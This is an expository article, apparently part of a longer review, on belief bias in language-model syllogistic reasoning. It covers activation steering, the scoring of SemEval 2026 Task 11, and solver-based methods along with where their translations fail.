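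One source of error is the writing of each step. A model trained to predict text tends to produce probable text, in its chain of thought as much as in its answer. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Prabhakar and colleagues in which probability affected models that reasoned step by step. The syllogism about cows and birds may be an example. The model supported its wrong verdict by writing that a bird is not a mammal, a common and true statement but not one of the premises.

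The other is the choice between chains of reasoning. A model that considers several chains may prefer one because its conclusion looks more plausible, even if every step in the rejected chain was correct. The models in *TuringSpace* that worked out a correct solution and then rejected it behaved in roughly this way.

Neither example shows that probability caused the error, and McCoy and colleagues offer both routes only as possibilities. They could not check whether improbable steps went wrong more often, or whether the model had found the right answer and discarded it, because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought.

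The remedy depends on how the errors arise. If they arise in individual steps, a program that checks each step would catch many of them. If the model discards good reasoning at the end, a better way of choosing between finished chains of reasoning would help more.

### Which part of training is responsible?

McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's mixed results to its training. Training on reasoning should make it good at following procedures, but it was probably also trained on a lot of text prediction, which should leave it sensitive to probability. This explanation fits the results but doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

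Reinforcement learning rarely rewards a model directly for ignoring common beliefs, because correct answers in mathematics and programming seldom contradict them. If the training reduces belief bias, it probably does so by teaching the model a general habit of working from what the question states.

A model can also learn that habit by imitation, without reinforcement learning of its own. When DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate R1's reasoning, the gap between believable and unbelievable valid syllogisms almost disappeared. But R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, which may still have been necessary to produce the habit in the first place.

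Some of the benefit may come from making existing abilities more reliable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest distillation of R1 could do almost all the three-digit additions in base 7, but rarely on its first attempt. Training that makes successful attempts more common could make the model far more reliable without teaching it anything new about number bases.

None of these studies isolates which training step reduces the errors or which leaves them in place. To find out, researchers would need copies of one model saved before and after each stage of training. They could then test every copy on the same conflict items and changed puzzles, with the same limit on reasoning length.

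### Adjusting the activations

The overlap between validity and plausibility suggests that pushing the model away from plausibility while it judges an argument could reduce the errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task and, separately, over the whole plausibility task. They subtracted the plausibility average from the validity average, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to one layer while the model gave one-word verdicts.

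Adjusting Qwen2.5-32B reduced its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 but raised accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The adjusted model still got almost one argument in five wrong, though its errors depended less on belief. Reasoning left a slightly larger content effect (0.095) but raised accuracy to 94.6%.

In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure may be a copying error, because the paper's main table gives the same accuracy for this model after reasoning. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that worked best, so both results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new problems.

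Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, had earlier built steering vectors from the model's behaviour, by contrasting activations that led to correct answers with those that led to biased ones. They tried both a fixed adjustment and one that depended on the input, and report that steering reduced the content effect and improved accuracy. This method doesn't require a theory of why the bias exists, but it also explains less about the cause.

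Maraia and colleagues steered the model towards an abstract version of the argument. They paired each syllogism with a copy that replaced its terms with letters, so "all flowers need water" became "all X need Y". They then trained small networks to predict the activations for the abstract version from those for the original. At test time, the model processes the argument once to give these networks their input, then again with their prediction blended into its activations.

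The table shows results averaged over three ordinary models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). The score, out of 100, is accuracy reduced in proportion to belief bias.

| Method | English | Six widely used languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 38.9 | 49.9 |
| Chain of thought | 62.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.2 | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| Steering | 96.5 | 83.5 | 63.8 |

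The steering networks were trained only on English, so their gains in other languages are impressive. But the comparison puts chain of thought at a disadvantage, because the models using it were limited to 512 tokens and had no special training, while the other two methods were trained on many syllogisms with the same 24 logical forms as the test.

The steering may also do more than remove content. If it only removed content, a model should at best match its own accuracy on arguments written in letters. In English, all six models in the study exceeded that accuracy, by 4 to 17%. The networks were trained to move each argument towards an abstract one of the same validity and away from one of the opposite validity, so they may have learned to recognise which of the 24 forms are valid.

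Steering has other drawbacks. At the strengths that worked best, the models became up to 5% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. They also became less accurate on general knowledge questions and, to a somewhat lesser extent, on reasoning questions. Users can switch steering off for such tasks, unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. But steering requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

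### A competition whose score punishes single mistakes

SemEval held a competition on this problem in January 2026, which allows a rough comparison of methods. The English test for the main task contained 191 syllogisms in varied wording. Other tasks added irrelevant premises, 11 more languages, or both. The score for the main task was

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

where accuracy and the content effect (CE) are both in percentage points. With 95% accuracy and a content effect of two points, the score is 95 / (1 + ln 3) = 45.3. With a content effect of zero, it is 95. If the content effect were a fraction, the first score would be about 93, so the units matter a great deal.

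A single mistake can lower a team's score by more than 40 points. Each of the four combinations of validity and plausibility had about 48 syllogisms, so one mistake lowers accuracy in its group by about two points, which produces a content effect of about one point under SemEval's formula. Two teams got one syllogism wrong and scored 57.7. Another team got four wrong but scored 95.8, because its mistakes were spread almost evenly over the four groups.

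Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated how much of the measured content effect could be due to chance. SemEval's measure ignores the sign of each gap between groups, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. A completely unbiased system with 98% accuracy should still show a content effect of about 2.3 points, enough to cut its score to less than half of a perfect one. Only four submissions to the main task had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show.

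SemEval's measure of the content effect can greatly overstate belief bias because it also counts a general tendency to accept or reject arguments. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested a system that got only 52% of valid arguments right but 98% of invalid ones. Its content effect was 26 points by SemEval's rule, but would be about −2 points by Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula, because whether a conclusion was believable made almost no difference.

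### Letting a program do the logic

At least nine teams scored a perfect 100 on the main task. Two of them used a language model to extract the argument's form and a fixed table to decide whether that form is valid (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*; Fu, He and colleagues, 2026, *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*).

In Muhamad and colleagues' method, the model replaces an argument's nouns with letters and its varied wording with plain "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". A program then identifies the type of each sentence and the position of the shared term in the premises. There are 256 such patterns, and 24 are valid if every term has at least one member. For example, the argument "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" has the types all, all, some, and the shared term comes first in both premises. This is one of the 24 valid patterns,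 so the program returns "valid". The program never receives the words "cats" and "dogs", so the plausibility of the conclusion can affect the result only through a mistake in the model's translation.

The table compares this method with others on the main task. Akinfaderin and Diallo's figures come from repeated tests on parts of the training data, and the other teams' figures are the results they reported.

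| System | Method | Accuracy | CE by SemEval's rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash translates, a table decides | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash decides alone | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Five classifiers vote, a solver settles close votes | 94.3% | 2.9 | 41.9 |
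| Kartáč and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking translates, a theorem prover decides | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |

Judging by the scores, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) looks half as good as the method with a table, but it got only about three more arguments wrong. It probably ran with thinking on, since that is the default for Gemini 3 models.

At least one of those "mistakes" is doubtful. The premises were that no bikes are cars and that every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion was that some vehicles are bikes. This follows from the second premise if at least one bike exists, as the competition assumes. Gemini answered "valid", which Muhamad and colleagues attribute to the believable conclusion. The official answer is "invalid" because the argument doesn't have the required form of a syllogism. Kartáč and colleagues found the same pattern in an argument about birds and animals. A system that uses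 the traditional table gets full marks on such items because the answer key follows the same tradition.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. Their result shows that a small model from 2024 can learn to do this task well without a solver. Another system trained on synthetic data, described in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), scored 100 on the multilingual task and on the English task with irrelevant premises. But training on formal notation doesn't guarantee success. The small models in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) learned from a mixture of ordinary language and logical symbols and scored only 27.8.

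Abstraction can also help a model that does its own reasoning. *Thinking in Schemas* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a substantially smaller content effect when models are given general schemas to follow. The schemas worked both as an instruction to large models and as training for smaller ones. But the notation matters. In an early experiment, Muhamad and colleagues got 92% accuracy with the original text, 99% with simple sentences about letters, 97% with the symbols of formal logic and 77% with a notation that lists each predicate and its arguments.

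### Where the translation fails

A theorem prover correctly judges whatever formulas it receives, so its mistakes come from the translation of the argument into formulas. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, these mistakes mostly made valid arguments look invalid. For example, one premise was that there are no humans that are not made of glass, which means that all humans are made of glass. The language model translated this as "no humans are made of glass", so the conclusion no longer followed. A similar mistake in an invalid argument usually leaves it invalid, which is why the theorem prover alone did so well on invalid arguments and so badly on valid ones.

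Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore consulted the solver only when their five classifiers split three to two, which happened for 76 of 960 arguments. The solver overruled the majority 30 times and was right in 19 of those cases, a net gain of eight arguments. If the solver were no better than the majority, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. All 11 wrong decisions rejected valid arguments, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content, so belief may affect the translation too, though 11 cases are too few to tell.

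The notation a model writes in can affect its accuracy as much as its understanding does. Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking (July 2025), a small reasoning model, to write formulas in the mathematical notation LaTeX, then automatically converted them to the prover's notation. Accuracy on their 500 validation arguments was 95.8%. When the model wrote directly in the prover's notation, accuracy fell to 86.0%, and 18% of its formulas contained syntax errors.

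The prover was still necessary. The model's accuracy was 84.2% when it judged the arguments itself and 79.2% when it judged its own formulas. Both figures are much lower than the 97.9% that an earlier Qwen3-4B reached with reasoning in Bertolazzi and colleagues' test. The more varied wording in the competition probably explains some of the difference. Token limits may also contribute, since the model sometimes reached them before finishing.

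Thinking made little difference to how well the small model translated. The version that always thinks scored 95.8%, and the version that never does scored 94.8%. Thinking helped a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, much more, raising its score from 77.8% to 91.4%.

Kartáč and colleagues attribute only two of their system's 21 errors on the validation arguments to the model. They attribute ten to wrong answers in the data and nine to ambiguous wording or the conventions of traditional logic. One ambiguous sentence, "it is not true that any flower is a plant", can mean that no flower is a plant or that not every flower is. The answer key used the first meaning and their system used the second.

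Translation between languages adds more problems. French uses *chien* for both "dog" and "canine", so "every dog is a canine" became "every *chien* is a *chien*", and Muhamad and colleagues' program rejected a valid argument because one of its three terms had disappeared. When they had the model translate the arguments into English first, accuracy on the multilingual task rose from 96.9% to 100%. When the multilingual arguments also included irrelevant premises, accuracy was only 90.6%, partly because the model sometimes picked the wrong premises to translate.

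### Would a solver help with altered puzzles?

McCoy and colleagues suggest giving a model parts that make no probabilistic judgements, such as a module that runs Python code. This clearly works for some altered tasks. For example, GPT-4 did much better on the letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets when it could use code to count positions.

Errors on changed riddles and puzzles are harder to fix this way, because the model has to translate the problem into the program's input. A model that treats part of a question as a typing error will write code for its corrected version of the question. In the riddle about the condemned man, one model's answer said that lions would be dead or very weak after three days without food. A theorem prover would have accepted that claim as a premise and derived that the lions' room was safe.
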